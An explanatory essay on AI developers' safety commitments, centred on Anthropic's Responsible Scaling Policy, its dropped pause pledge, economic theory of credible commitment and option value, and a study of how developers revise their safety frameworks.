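# The costs of making AI safety commitments impossible to renegotiate

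## What AI safety commitments are and how firmly they bind

AI safety commitments are public promises by AI developers to take or avoid certain actions in order to limit the risk from their systems. The best known come from frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, and cover catastrophic risks, such as a model helping an amateur build a biological weapon or thieves copying a model and removing its safeguards. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first full document of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. By March 2026, eleven other companies had adopted similar documents, known as safety frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

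Most AI safety commitments are voluntary, and the company that wrote one can usually rewrite it. Outsiders therefore have limited reason to rely on it, especially when keeping it would hurt the company, which is the situation it exists for. A commitment that nobody could rewrite would give more assurance, but AI changes fast, and a rule that looked sensible in 2023 may be a poor fit for the models of 2026.

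### An if-then commitment from start to finish

Safety frameworks are typically built from if-then commitments. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes the form. If a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. These commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about the danger can accept the same text. People who expect the capability soon will expect the safeguards soon, while those who think it is very far off will expect to do little more than some testing.

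Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 2025 to February 2026, contains a fully worked-out if-then commitment. The "if" is a capability threshold called CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them.

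Anthropic first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had tested in full. That meant either a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The company had to do a comprehensive assessment only if the model met one of these conditions. It then had to map how someone might use the model to cause a catastrophe, test the relevant skills, and try hard to draw those skills out. For this it used versions without the training that makes a model refuse, since refusals might not stop a thief or a skilled jailbreaker. It also had to forecast, informally, how far the model's scores might rise before the next round of testing. If Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

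The "then" was a package of safeguards against misuse and theft, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3. For misuse, the company needed evidence from red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, that realistic adversaries were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the model. The security standard required protecting the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not from state programmes that single out Anthropic. The company expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees on security work to meet that standard.

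If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would first look for a stopgap that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some kinds of answer or moving the weights to an isolated network. If it found none, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete weights it could not protect. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. The company said these stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary".

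Anthropic ran every stage. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision on whether a model was below the threshold and whether the safeguards were sufficient. They shared the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board, before going ahead, but they did not need an outsider's agreement.

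### From stated intention to technical lock

Two promises with identical wording can differ greatly in how hard they are to escape. The weakest form is a stated intention. For example, Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He may well mean it, but he does not say what evidence would change the company's view or who would check.

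The White House commitments of September 2026 are hardly any firmer. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up four layers of control: internal monitoring of what models can do and how they behave, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from the other three. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

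Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House did not announce any enforcement mechanism, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the terms as "police yourselves". The signatures probably make it more embarrassing to walk away, and, unlike with a lone statement, six rivals made the same promise on the same day. But the signatures don't give anyone the power to make the companies keep their promises.

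The next firmest kind of commitment is the freely revisable policy, a written document detailed enough for outsiders to check but which its author can change at will. One example is Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls the goals "not hard commitments" and the Roadmap "subject to change", though the company also promises to try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot reach it. Such goals can still lead to results. One was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched the combined efforts of the outsiders in Anthropic's bug-bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company completed this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

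A policy is harder to change when it has a revision procedure, as the RSP does. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new text, with a record of the differences, no later than the day it takes effect. These requirements make quiet or impulsive changes harder, but they give no veto to the Trust or to anyone outside the company.

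Contracts and charters bind more firmly because courts recognise them. Anthropic said in 2023 that its corporate charter gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a special class of shares with the power to elect directors, eventually a majority of them. Management could not cancel that power by revising a published policy, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it, even without the trustees' consent.

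A company cannot itself change the basic duty that a statute imposes. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that dislikes the duty has to persuade the legislature to repeal it or a court to strike it down.

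The last rung is the technical lock, which uses hardware or software to make a breach physically difficult instead of merely punishable. Existing examples are modest. Anthropic (2026) lists on its page of policy updates a 2024 plan for multi-party authorisation, under which no employee would hold standing, high-privilege access to a model's weights. In version 3.4 the company goes further, but only in its recommendations for the whole industry, where it states that developers will likely need controls that even the chief executive cannot get around once AI can automate research. Such controls restrain individuals, but the company that installed them could presumably remove them, so binding the company itself would require giving an outside party partial control of the lock.

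### Enforceable and non-renegotiable

A commitment can be binding in two senses. It is enforceable if someone can compel its maker to keep it, and non-renegotiable if nobody can change its terms.

A commitment can be enforceable without being fixed. A court will order a borrower to repay a loan, but the borrower and lender can still agree to change its terms. Under SB 53, an AI developer that ignores its own published framework risks a penalty, but it can rewrite that framework unilaterally. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

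A promise to a friend who has since died is non-renegotiable, because the only person who could have released the promisor is gone. It is also unenforceable, because no court will hear the case. The White House accord is somewhat similar. No single company can amend a text that six companies and a president signed, but a company that neglected it would face no penalty.

Renegotiation also differs from breach, because it changes a commitment with the consent of those who can release its maker. How firmly a commitment binds therefore depends largely on who they are. For a loan it is the lender, and for a statute the legislature. For the RSP it is Anthropic's own board, so the company can release itself. At the other extreme, where an outsider can enforce the terms and nobody can change them, a mistaken rule may stay in force even though the people it is meant to protect would be better off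 without it. This is called lock-in, and it is the main danger of making a promise too firm.

### The pledge to pause and its removal

The history of the RSP illustrates these distinctions. From 2023 Anthropic presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund recount that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Many readers took the pledge as binding, although a footnote contained an escape clause.

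Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without it. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. Models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. An extensive laboratory trial left the matter open too, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic had applied the safeguards anyway, as a precaution, but its own uncertainty made a weak case for asking others to act.
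- The political climate had turned against regulation. Governments were putting competitiveness and growth first, and discussion of safety had gained little traction at the federal level in the United States.
- One company could hardly meet the requirements at the higher levels alone. Anthropic cited a report from the research institute RAND, in which the security level designed to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

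Ambiguity and politics explain why the thresholds had failed to bring other companies and governments along, which was one of the original aims, but they do not make a pause any harder to carry out. Only the third reason bears directly on whether Anthropic could keep its word, and even a company that cannot build the required safeguards can still pause. Anthropic's argument against pausing, given in the policy itself, is that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund largely accept this argument, though they report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments. They also report the company's further justification that the old rules gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed.

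Anthropic replaced the pledge with three things. It moved its most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it promises to advocate but does not commit to following unilaterally. It created the Frontier Safety Roadmap to set out its own goals. And it promised to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. An outside reviewer must examine a report if it covers models past the automated-research threshold and its public version omits important information.

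Anthropic kept its existing protections and still commits to safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. For future protections, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to start at a high level, which it could lower if competitors did not match it. Under the new policy, it starts lower and moves up if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. With such a lead, it still has a duty to delay, but only until it no longer believes the lead is significant.

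The company has revised the policy four more times since, without restoring the pledge. In version 3.1, released in April 2026, Anthropic made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers, and version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists that change along with an updated threshold for automated research. Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, is the ninth version since 2023.

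The difference soon had practical consequences. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Under version 2.2, crossing a comparable threshold would have required at least security against theft by states. Under version 3.4, that level of security is a recommendation to the industry. The company's own plans at this point include ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development and systematic tests of how its models behave.

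Yet three weeks later Anthropic held a model back. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking, and that Amodei might extend the delay in January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. So a developer may pause without having pledged to, but outsiders lack a good reason to count on it the next time, when the developer may have more to lose. A firmer promise could supply that reason, but it would hold the company to thresholds that it had already found hard to apply. It therefore matters how hard such a promise is to change, and for whom.

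## Why a promise that can be changed at will is worth less

A pledge to pause should change what people do long before any pause. A researcher takes a job at the developer, a legislator lets a bill wait, or a rival writes a similar policy, partly because they expect the developer to keep its pledge. By the time a pause is due, they have already acted, so keeping the pledge gains the developer little more, but it would still give up just as much by pausing. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that is best to announce today is not the one its maker will want to follow later.

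### Time inconsistency and credible commitment

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the standard account, gives the example of a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built there, but once houses exist, it is worth paying for dams to protect them. If people believed a government that ruled out dams, they would stay away and no dams would be needed. But people can see that the government will protect the houses once they exist, so they build them, and the army's engineers then build dams and levees.

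Kydland and Prescott also set this out formally for two periods. The government chooses policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the public responds with decisions $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $S$ measures how well things turn out for society. People look ahead, so $x_1$ depends on what they expect $\pi_2$ to be. A government that waits until the second period and then does its best takes $x_1$ as given, and chooses $\pi_2$ so that

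$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} = 0$$

(where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the rules by which the public responds). A government that could fix $\pi_2$ from the start would add another term to the left-hand side:

$$\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right]$$

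This term is the effect of the later policy on earlier behaviour. By the second period that behaviour is in the past, so the government ignores the effect. The two choices agree only if expectations do not affect earlier behaviour, or if earlier behaviour does not affect $S$. For a safety commitment, $x_1$ might be the researcher's decision to take the job and $\pi_2$ the developer's decision to pause.

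This problem can arise without bad faith or short-sightedness. Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone agrees on the goal and that the government knows what its actions will do. Even so, a government that picks the best mix of inflation and unemployment in each period ends up with more inflation, and no less unemployment, than one that has to keep prices stable. This happens because nothing makes later policymakers count the effect of their choices on earlier expectations. A pause pledge has the same structure, but the developer's incentives make it harder to keep. Kydland and Prescott's government wants what is best for society, while a developer also has to consider revenue and competitors, so it may want to drop the pledge even when society would still prefer a pause.

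The remedy is a credible commitment, a promise that others have reason to expect its maker to keep even when breaking it would benefit the maker. The idea comes mostly from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls noticing in graduate school that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight.

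Slantchev's lecture notes *Credible Commitments* (2014) list three ways to make a threat or promise believable: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk. Giving an outsider partial control of a lock on a model's weights would reduce a developer's freedom, and a fine for breaking the pledge would change its payoffs. A policy that the developer can rewrite relies mostly on reputation. According to *Conditional Recall* (2025), which reviews such devices, reputation works only when others can monitor accurately and the players are patient. Contracts are also limited because nobody can specify everything in advance and enforcement is expensive.

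### The pledge to pause in numbers

Suppose a developer pledges to pause if its model crosses some threshold. If outsiders believe the pledge, their trust is worth 5 to the developer, in better recruits, easier funding and friendlier politics. There is a 30% chance that the model will cross the threshold, and pausing would then mean a loss of 8. If the developer cannot escape the pledge, the pledge is worth 5 − 0.3 × 8 = 2.6, so even a purely self-interested developer would sign.

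Now suppose that it can revoke the pledge at will. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer already has the 5, and it can choose between losing 8 and losing nothing. It revokes. But outsiders can do this sum as well, so they never trust the pledge to begin with, and it earns nothing. The freedom to revoke looks like an advantage, yet it costs the developer 2.6. (The developer would do better still if outsiders were naive, since it could then collect the 5 and never pause. That works until the first time it revokes.)

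A developer gains from the locked pledge only while the chance of crossing the threshold is below 62.5%. As models improve, crossing becomes more likely, and a developer that would once have accepted the lock may refuse it. A binding promise is therefore easiest to get early, when the developer knows least about whether the threshold is in the right place, and the calculation above assumes that it is.

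Developers can seldom revise real policies without losing something. Suppose the developer would lose 3, in effort and embarrassment, by revising the pledge. Suppose also that it would lose 2 by pausing in half of the cases where the model crosses the threshold and 14 in the other half, so the average loss from a pause is still 8. The developer will then pause when it would lose 2 and revise the pledge when it would lose 14. If outsiders give it half the trust for a pledge they expect it to keep half the time, it gains 2.5. Its expected loss is 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75, because it loses either 2 by pausing or 3 by revising. The pledge is worth 1.75, which is less than the locked version but more than nothing. However, it fails whenever a pause would cause the larger loss, and those may well be the cases with the most capable models.

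### Renegotiation without the public

Contract theorists have found that renegotiation can do damage even though it requires the agreement of everyone with a say. A change that suits all the parties later may destroy the incentive the contract was supposed to create.

*Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1990) shows that being able to renegotiate a contract can make it less effective. Suppose an owner cannot see how hard a manager works, and so offers a payment of 100 if a project succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the manager works hard, the chance of success is 80%. Once the manager has done the work, but before anyone knows the result, the payment is a gamble worth 80 on average. A cautious manager would rather have 70 for certain, and the owner would rather pay 70 than an average of 80, so both gain from changing the contract. But a manager who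 expects to be offered 70 regardless has no reason to work hard, and an owner who realises this cannot safely make the offer. The paper finds that if the parties can renegotiate at this stage, no contract can make the manager certain to work hard.

Dewatripont (1988) examined contracts that two parties sign partly to influence a third. For example, an established firm might sign a labour contract that commits it to high output, to discourage a competitor from entering the market. If the competitor enters anyway, the firm and its workers may both prefer to rewrite the contract, and a competitor that foresees this is unlikely to be deterred. In Dewatripont's analysis, some of the deterrent effect survives when the firm and its workers have different information, because this makes it harder for them to agree on new terms.

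A safety framework resembles Dewatripont's case because the developer writes it largely for the benefit of people outside the company. But the developer has no counterparty to renegotiate with. At Anthropic, for example, the board can release the company from its commitments. The public bears the risk if the company drops a safeguard, but the company doesn't have to get the public's consent or compensate it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto, is probably the closest thing the public has to a representative.

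Oliver Habryka, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, compared a promise that can be changed at will to a privacy policy in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post by Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite of that policy. In his example, a website promises never to share private messages. After a user writes some, the site changes the policy, as one of its clauses allows, and sends the messages to third parties. The site has complied with its policy throughout, but the user wrote the messages because of the old version and can't take them back.

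### Who relied on the pause pledge

People who rely on a safety commitment can make decisions that are hard to reverse. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, includes complaints from the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. He argued that Anthropic and its staff had presented its safety commitments as firmer than they were. He said they had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. He also thought it plausible, though he couldn't confirm it, that the commitments had helped to raise money from safety-conscious investors.

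In reply, Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that the RSP had played some role in recruitment, though he thought talk of Anthropic not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. He said the aim on regulation had been the opposite, because a company that showed its if-then commitments working would make it easier to write them into law. He wouldn't discuss fundraising, except to point out that the company raised its first large round well before the policy.

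Rivals are the hardest group to assess. Mowshowitz credits the RSP with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks of their own, but they may not have copied an actual pause. Karnofsky thinks that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by one developer as an opportunity. If he is right, even a perfectly credible pledge would not have led them to show much restraint.

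People with no connection to Anthropic also seem to have based their plans on the RSP. Habryka says he repeatedly had the same conversation with people who thought it important to beat China. When he objected that China would steal the model weights, they answered that Anthropic had committed to withstand such theft, so it must be possible. He believes that without the RSP, more of them would have known how hard it is to prevent the theft, and some would have chosen a different strategy.

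### Was the policy ever binding?

Habryka says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound them to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. He also quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, responding to a critic who had complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger answered that the conditions under which Anthropic "commits to pausing" were very clear, and that the critic could not have read the document. Habryka concludes that dropping the pledge broke a meaningful promise, even though the text had always allowed revisions.

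Hubinger replies that he was defending only the narrower claim that the policy stated where the lines were. Whether Anthropic might later move them, he argues, is a separate question. Thomas agreed that people had taken this quotation out of context. But he conceded that much of the original text, and many statements by employees in 2023 and 2024, had presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than the new version reflects. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism.

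Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text specifically warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He helped devise such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and says that getting one company to pause alone was never a core goal. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that the pledge was binding, and that Anthropic is responsible for that. But he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, or who made important decisions because of it. A commenter called aysja had written that people chose careers because of the pledge. Karnofsky thinks there is probably some truth in such claims, but doesn't find the evidence convincing so far.

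The evidence is thin, consisting mostly of Habryka's recollections and a few old comment threads. Thomas's concession is more persuasive because it comes from an employee who had little to gain by making it. Karnofsky's defence and Habryka's complaint are largely compatible. The written policy allowed revision, but the people who spoke for it often made it sound more binding, and listeners form their expectations from both.

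Karnofsky also rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work. That difficulty was real, like the cost of 3 in the example, but it was internal and did nothing to warn outsiders. Thomas says that staff had wide access to early discussions of something like the new policy from January 2025. Someone outside Anthropic deciding in autumn 2025 how much to trust the pledge would not have known that a senior employee had spent months trying to remove it.

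Hardly any of the critics wanted Anthropic to keep the pledge merely because it had made it. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it, but still wants to hold it accountable for breaking a promise. These positions are consistent because criticism is almost the only penalty for breaking a voluntary commitment, and without a penalty the next commitment will be worth even less. Mowshowitz and Habryka already object when Anthropic employees describe the new policy's terms as commitments, and would prefer the word "intending".

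Karnofsky worries that a presumption against loosening commitments makes companies afraid to admit mistakes, and he would like people to judge each revision on its merits. He wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but he doesn't want every change to be hard. However, outsiders often can't tell whether the reasons for a change are good. The company knows far more than they do about its models and safeguards, and it has an interest in concluding that its reasons are good. A presumption against loosening is crude, but outsiders can apply it without relying on the company's own account of the merits.

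Karnofsky's stronger argument is that a policy can be useful without being binding. When a company sets a public goal, everyone who works there knows that the leadership cares about it and will be embarrassed to miss it. Karnofsky believes this is why Anthropic's models became as resistant as they are to jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological weapons. The work involved many teams with other priorities, and he doubts it would have happened without something like the RSP. Habryka is less impressed by the result, and guessed that about ten hours of effort would still defeat the safeguards of essentially any model. A commenter who had helped to break Anthropic's biological filters put that job at around forty hours. Even if Karnofsky is right, the effect depends on employees taking the goal seriously. That gives outsiders some reason to expect effort, but much less reason to expect a costly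 pause.

### How developers have revised their frameworks

Embarrassment works only if people notice that a commitment has changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute released in September, measured how easily people could notice such changes. Zhu collected the safety frameworks of twelve developers, along with everything the companies had published to explain their revisions. Only seven had issued more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them, recording whether each had stayed the same, become stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document or appeared for the first time. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected a commitment's scope or trigger, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what had to follow, or how much the company would disclose.

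Developers made 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them (75%), they weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations.

Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of a revision would learn that a given commitment had changed, and in which direction. Eight of the twelve pairs came with such an account. The other four were all from xAI, which published no account of its revisions. The eight pairs contained 392 material changes, including new commitments, and for 252 of these (64%) the reader would not learn both facts. In 134 of the 252 cases, the developer mentioned the general kind of commitment involved, so a careful reader would know where to look. In the remaining 118, or 30% of all the changes, the developer did not mention even the kind of commitment.

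In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the original wording of its pause pledge with a promise to act promptly to reduce the interim risk, starting with stopgap measures. Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account. OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep enabling external research and government access to its models, and none of the twelve items in its changelog covered it. Meta, by contrast, stated openly that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

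Developers were also less clear about weakenings, failing to announce 70% of them clearly, compared with 52% of strengthenings. If mentioning the general kind of commitment counts as an announcement, those figures fall to 33% and 30%, so the difference comes mainly from vague descriptions rather than complete omissions. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may be more enthusiastic about what they have added.

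For example, when Anthropic removed the pause pledge in version 3.0 of the RSP, it explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments. But readers could not clearly identify 58 of the revision's 86 material changes from the company's account. One of those 58 removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its other revisions, but not for this one, its largest. Zhu's 64% figure excludes those five, which are the most transparent revisions in the field.

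On nine occasions, developers replaced a file without giving it a new version number, although only two of those replacements made a material difference. When changes are this hard to follow, revising a commitment does less damage to a company's reputation, and outsiders have less reason to rely on the next version. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change.

The percentages are less reliable than they look. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and other runs and versions of Claude did all the independent checks. Zhu, the only human coder, wrote the rules, reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually, and accepted the rest after a spot-check of 45 found one error. The second coders agreed well with Zhu on which changes were material and in which direction they went, but their agreement on which changes counted as announced fell below the usual minimum for even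 tentative conclusions. One late round of corrections cut the share of completely unmentioned changes from 53% to about 30%, though the broader figure barely moved from 67%. The 64% figure counts individual commitments, and it falls to 49% when counted by document section. Without a comparison with other industries, it is hard to say whether AI developers are unusually bad at this.

The finding that 75% of changes were weakenings needs even more care because it leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them from a single revision by Meta. Counting them would reduce weakenings to just under half of all material changes. Zhu also classed a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Excluding those mixed cases lowers the 75% to 70%.

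A weaker text is not necessarily a worse policy. Zhu compared each commitment with its predecessor but did not assess whether the predecessor was any good. A developer weakens its commitment if it raises a threshold because the old one kept flagging harmless models, or if it stops doing a useless test. Microsoft now promises to discuss improvements to its framework at least every twelve months instead of every six, which is weaker but may make no difference to safety. Zhu also counts it as a weakening that Anthropic replaced its fourfold-compute trigger for full assessments with regular Risk Reports. Whether that made anyone less safe depends on how well a fourfold increase in compute tracked danger, and on what the company now does between reports.

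## What the power to revise is worth under deep uncertainty

A developer may weaken a commitment because it has learned that the old version was a mistake. If it cannot change the commitment, it cannot act on what it has learned. Economists call the value lost this way option value, which is the expected gain from being able to decide later, with more knowledge, instead of committing now.

### How to calculate option value

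The idea comes from the economics of conservation. In a 1974 paper, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wild area or leave it alone. Someone who leaves a forest alone this year can still build there next year, but a cleared forest is hard to restore. If people will know more next year, building now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Arrow and Fisher showed that this loss counts against building even for a planner who doesn't mind risk. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, also published in 1974, Claude Henry similarly found that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose irreversible projects too often.

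Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in their 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty*. In one of their examples, a firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10% interest, building today is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773 on average, $173 more than building today.

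For a safety commitment, the irreversible step is locking the rule. The option value is the expected value of the best choice made after learning, minus the value of the best choice fixed now:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_a u(a,s)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_s\left[u(a,s)\right]$$

Here $a$ is the rule, $s$ is the true state of the world, and $u(a,s)$ measures how well the rule turns out in that state. $V$ is never negative, because someone who learns something new can always keep the old rule. But this holds only if the person choosing later has the same goals as the person choosing now, and time inconsistency gives a developer reasons to want something different later.

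Suppose the risk from a model is equally likely to be high or low. A strict rule causes a loss of 4 if the risk is low, because the developer holds back a harmless product, and no loss if the risk is high. A loose rule causes a loss of 10 if the risk is high and none if it is low.

| | Cost if risk is high | Cost if risk is low | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule, locked | 0 | 4 | 2 |
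| Loose rule, locked | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Right rule chosen after learning | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best locked rule is the strict one, with an expected cost of 2. Perfect revision costs 0, so the option is worth 2.

Now suppose that with probability $q$ the developer chooses the loose rule regardless of what it learns, perhaps because a competitor is about to overtake it. The loose rule has an expected loss of 5, so revision has an expected loss of $5q$. Revision is better than the lock only when $q$ is below 0.4.

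That allowance assumes the developer always learns the truth. If its tests are right only 80% of the time, the risk still has a 20% chance of being high after a reassuring result. The loose rule then costs 2 on average and the strict rule 3.2, so an honest developer loosens. After an alarming result it stays strict, at an average cost of 0.8. Its overall average cost with revision is therefore 1.4, so the option to revise is worth only 0.6, and revision beats the lock only if $q$ is below about 0.17. If the tests are right just 70% of the time, the option is worth nothing. Even after a reassuring result, the strict rule costs slightly less than the loose one (2.8 against 3), so an honest developer would never loosen, and a less honest one could only use the option to do harm.

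### The argument from poor foresight

Karnofsky's case for flexibility in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is an informal argument about option value. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A rigid commitment helps only if its authors foresaw the future well enough to pick the right one. If they did, it makes the wrong action harder later. If they didn't, it makes the right action harder.
2. People foresee the development of AI poorly.
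3. So rigid commitments about AI will often prevent the right action, or force a company to pay a great deal for a small gain in safety.

Karnofsky's evidence for the second premise comes largely from his own record. The proposal he worked on with METR in 2023 included an escape clause that let a developer keep going if its rivals did, provided it said openly that AI systems, including its own, now posed an immediate danger of catastrophe. He thinks this rested on an overestimate of how much tests would reveal about the danger, or of how willing policymakers would be to treat AI as dangerous until proved safe. He also takes responsibility for emphasising the theft of model weights. Anthropic worked hard on limiting how fast data could leave its systems, and he worries that it neglected many duller fixes that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

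Karnofsky says mistakes like these do damage in several ways. They take up the time of the people who care most about safety. Staff who find a requirement unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose. And burdensome rules with little benefit can turn people against safety work in general.

But foresight hasn't always failed. Anthropic set a goal of resisting jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological weapons before it knew how to do so. Karnofsky judges that the goal was ambitious but achievable, though he is less sure that it deserved all the effort. So the second premise is true of only some commitments, and a company could reasonably lock in the ones it understands best.

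Flexibility also requires more than poor foresight to be valuable, because the developer has to know more when it finally decides. Anthropic's biology tests and laboratory trial had left it unsure whether the risk was high or low, which put it close to the position of the developer whose tests are right 70% of the time. The argument for flexibility is stronger for safeguards, since Anthropic had learned more about which ones were feasible and what they cost.

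Karnofsky also needs to assume that developers will use their freedom reasonably well. He concedes that "with flexibility to do the right thing comes flexibility to do nothing". He hopes that outsiders will push the weaker companies to improve by comparing companies' risk reports and roadmaps. He expects a company that cares little about safety to abandon a strict pledge as soon as it becomes burdensome, so the company might as well not make one. That is a good argument against relying on voluntary pledges, but a much weaker one against a law or contract, which such a company couldn't simply abandon.

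### When deployment is the irreversible step

Arrow and Fisher's reasoning favoured leaving the forest alone. The counterpart in AI may be keeping a model off the market. Option value may therefore favour restraint, because a developer can end a pause at any time but can't recall stolen weights or undo a catastrophe.

The choice of interim rule matters a great deal if the developer must make it before learning how high the risk is. If it starts strict and the risk turns out to be low, it loses 1, the part of the benefit it forgoes before loosening. If it starts loose and the risk turns out to be high, it loses the full 10, because the harm is already done. A developer that starts strict and then revises perfectly has an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 2 for the strict lock. One that starts loose has an expected loss of 5, the same as if it had locked the loose rule, so the power to revise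 is worth nothing to it. This counts against version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, under which future protections start low and may rise later.

Delay can also be irreversible. A company that waits may permanently lose customers and influence, and Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. The option to pause later may also expire. In the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) argues that Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and spend its lead on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If that is right, the freedom to pause later isn't worth much unless the company is willing to fall behind.

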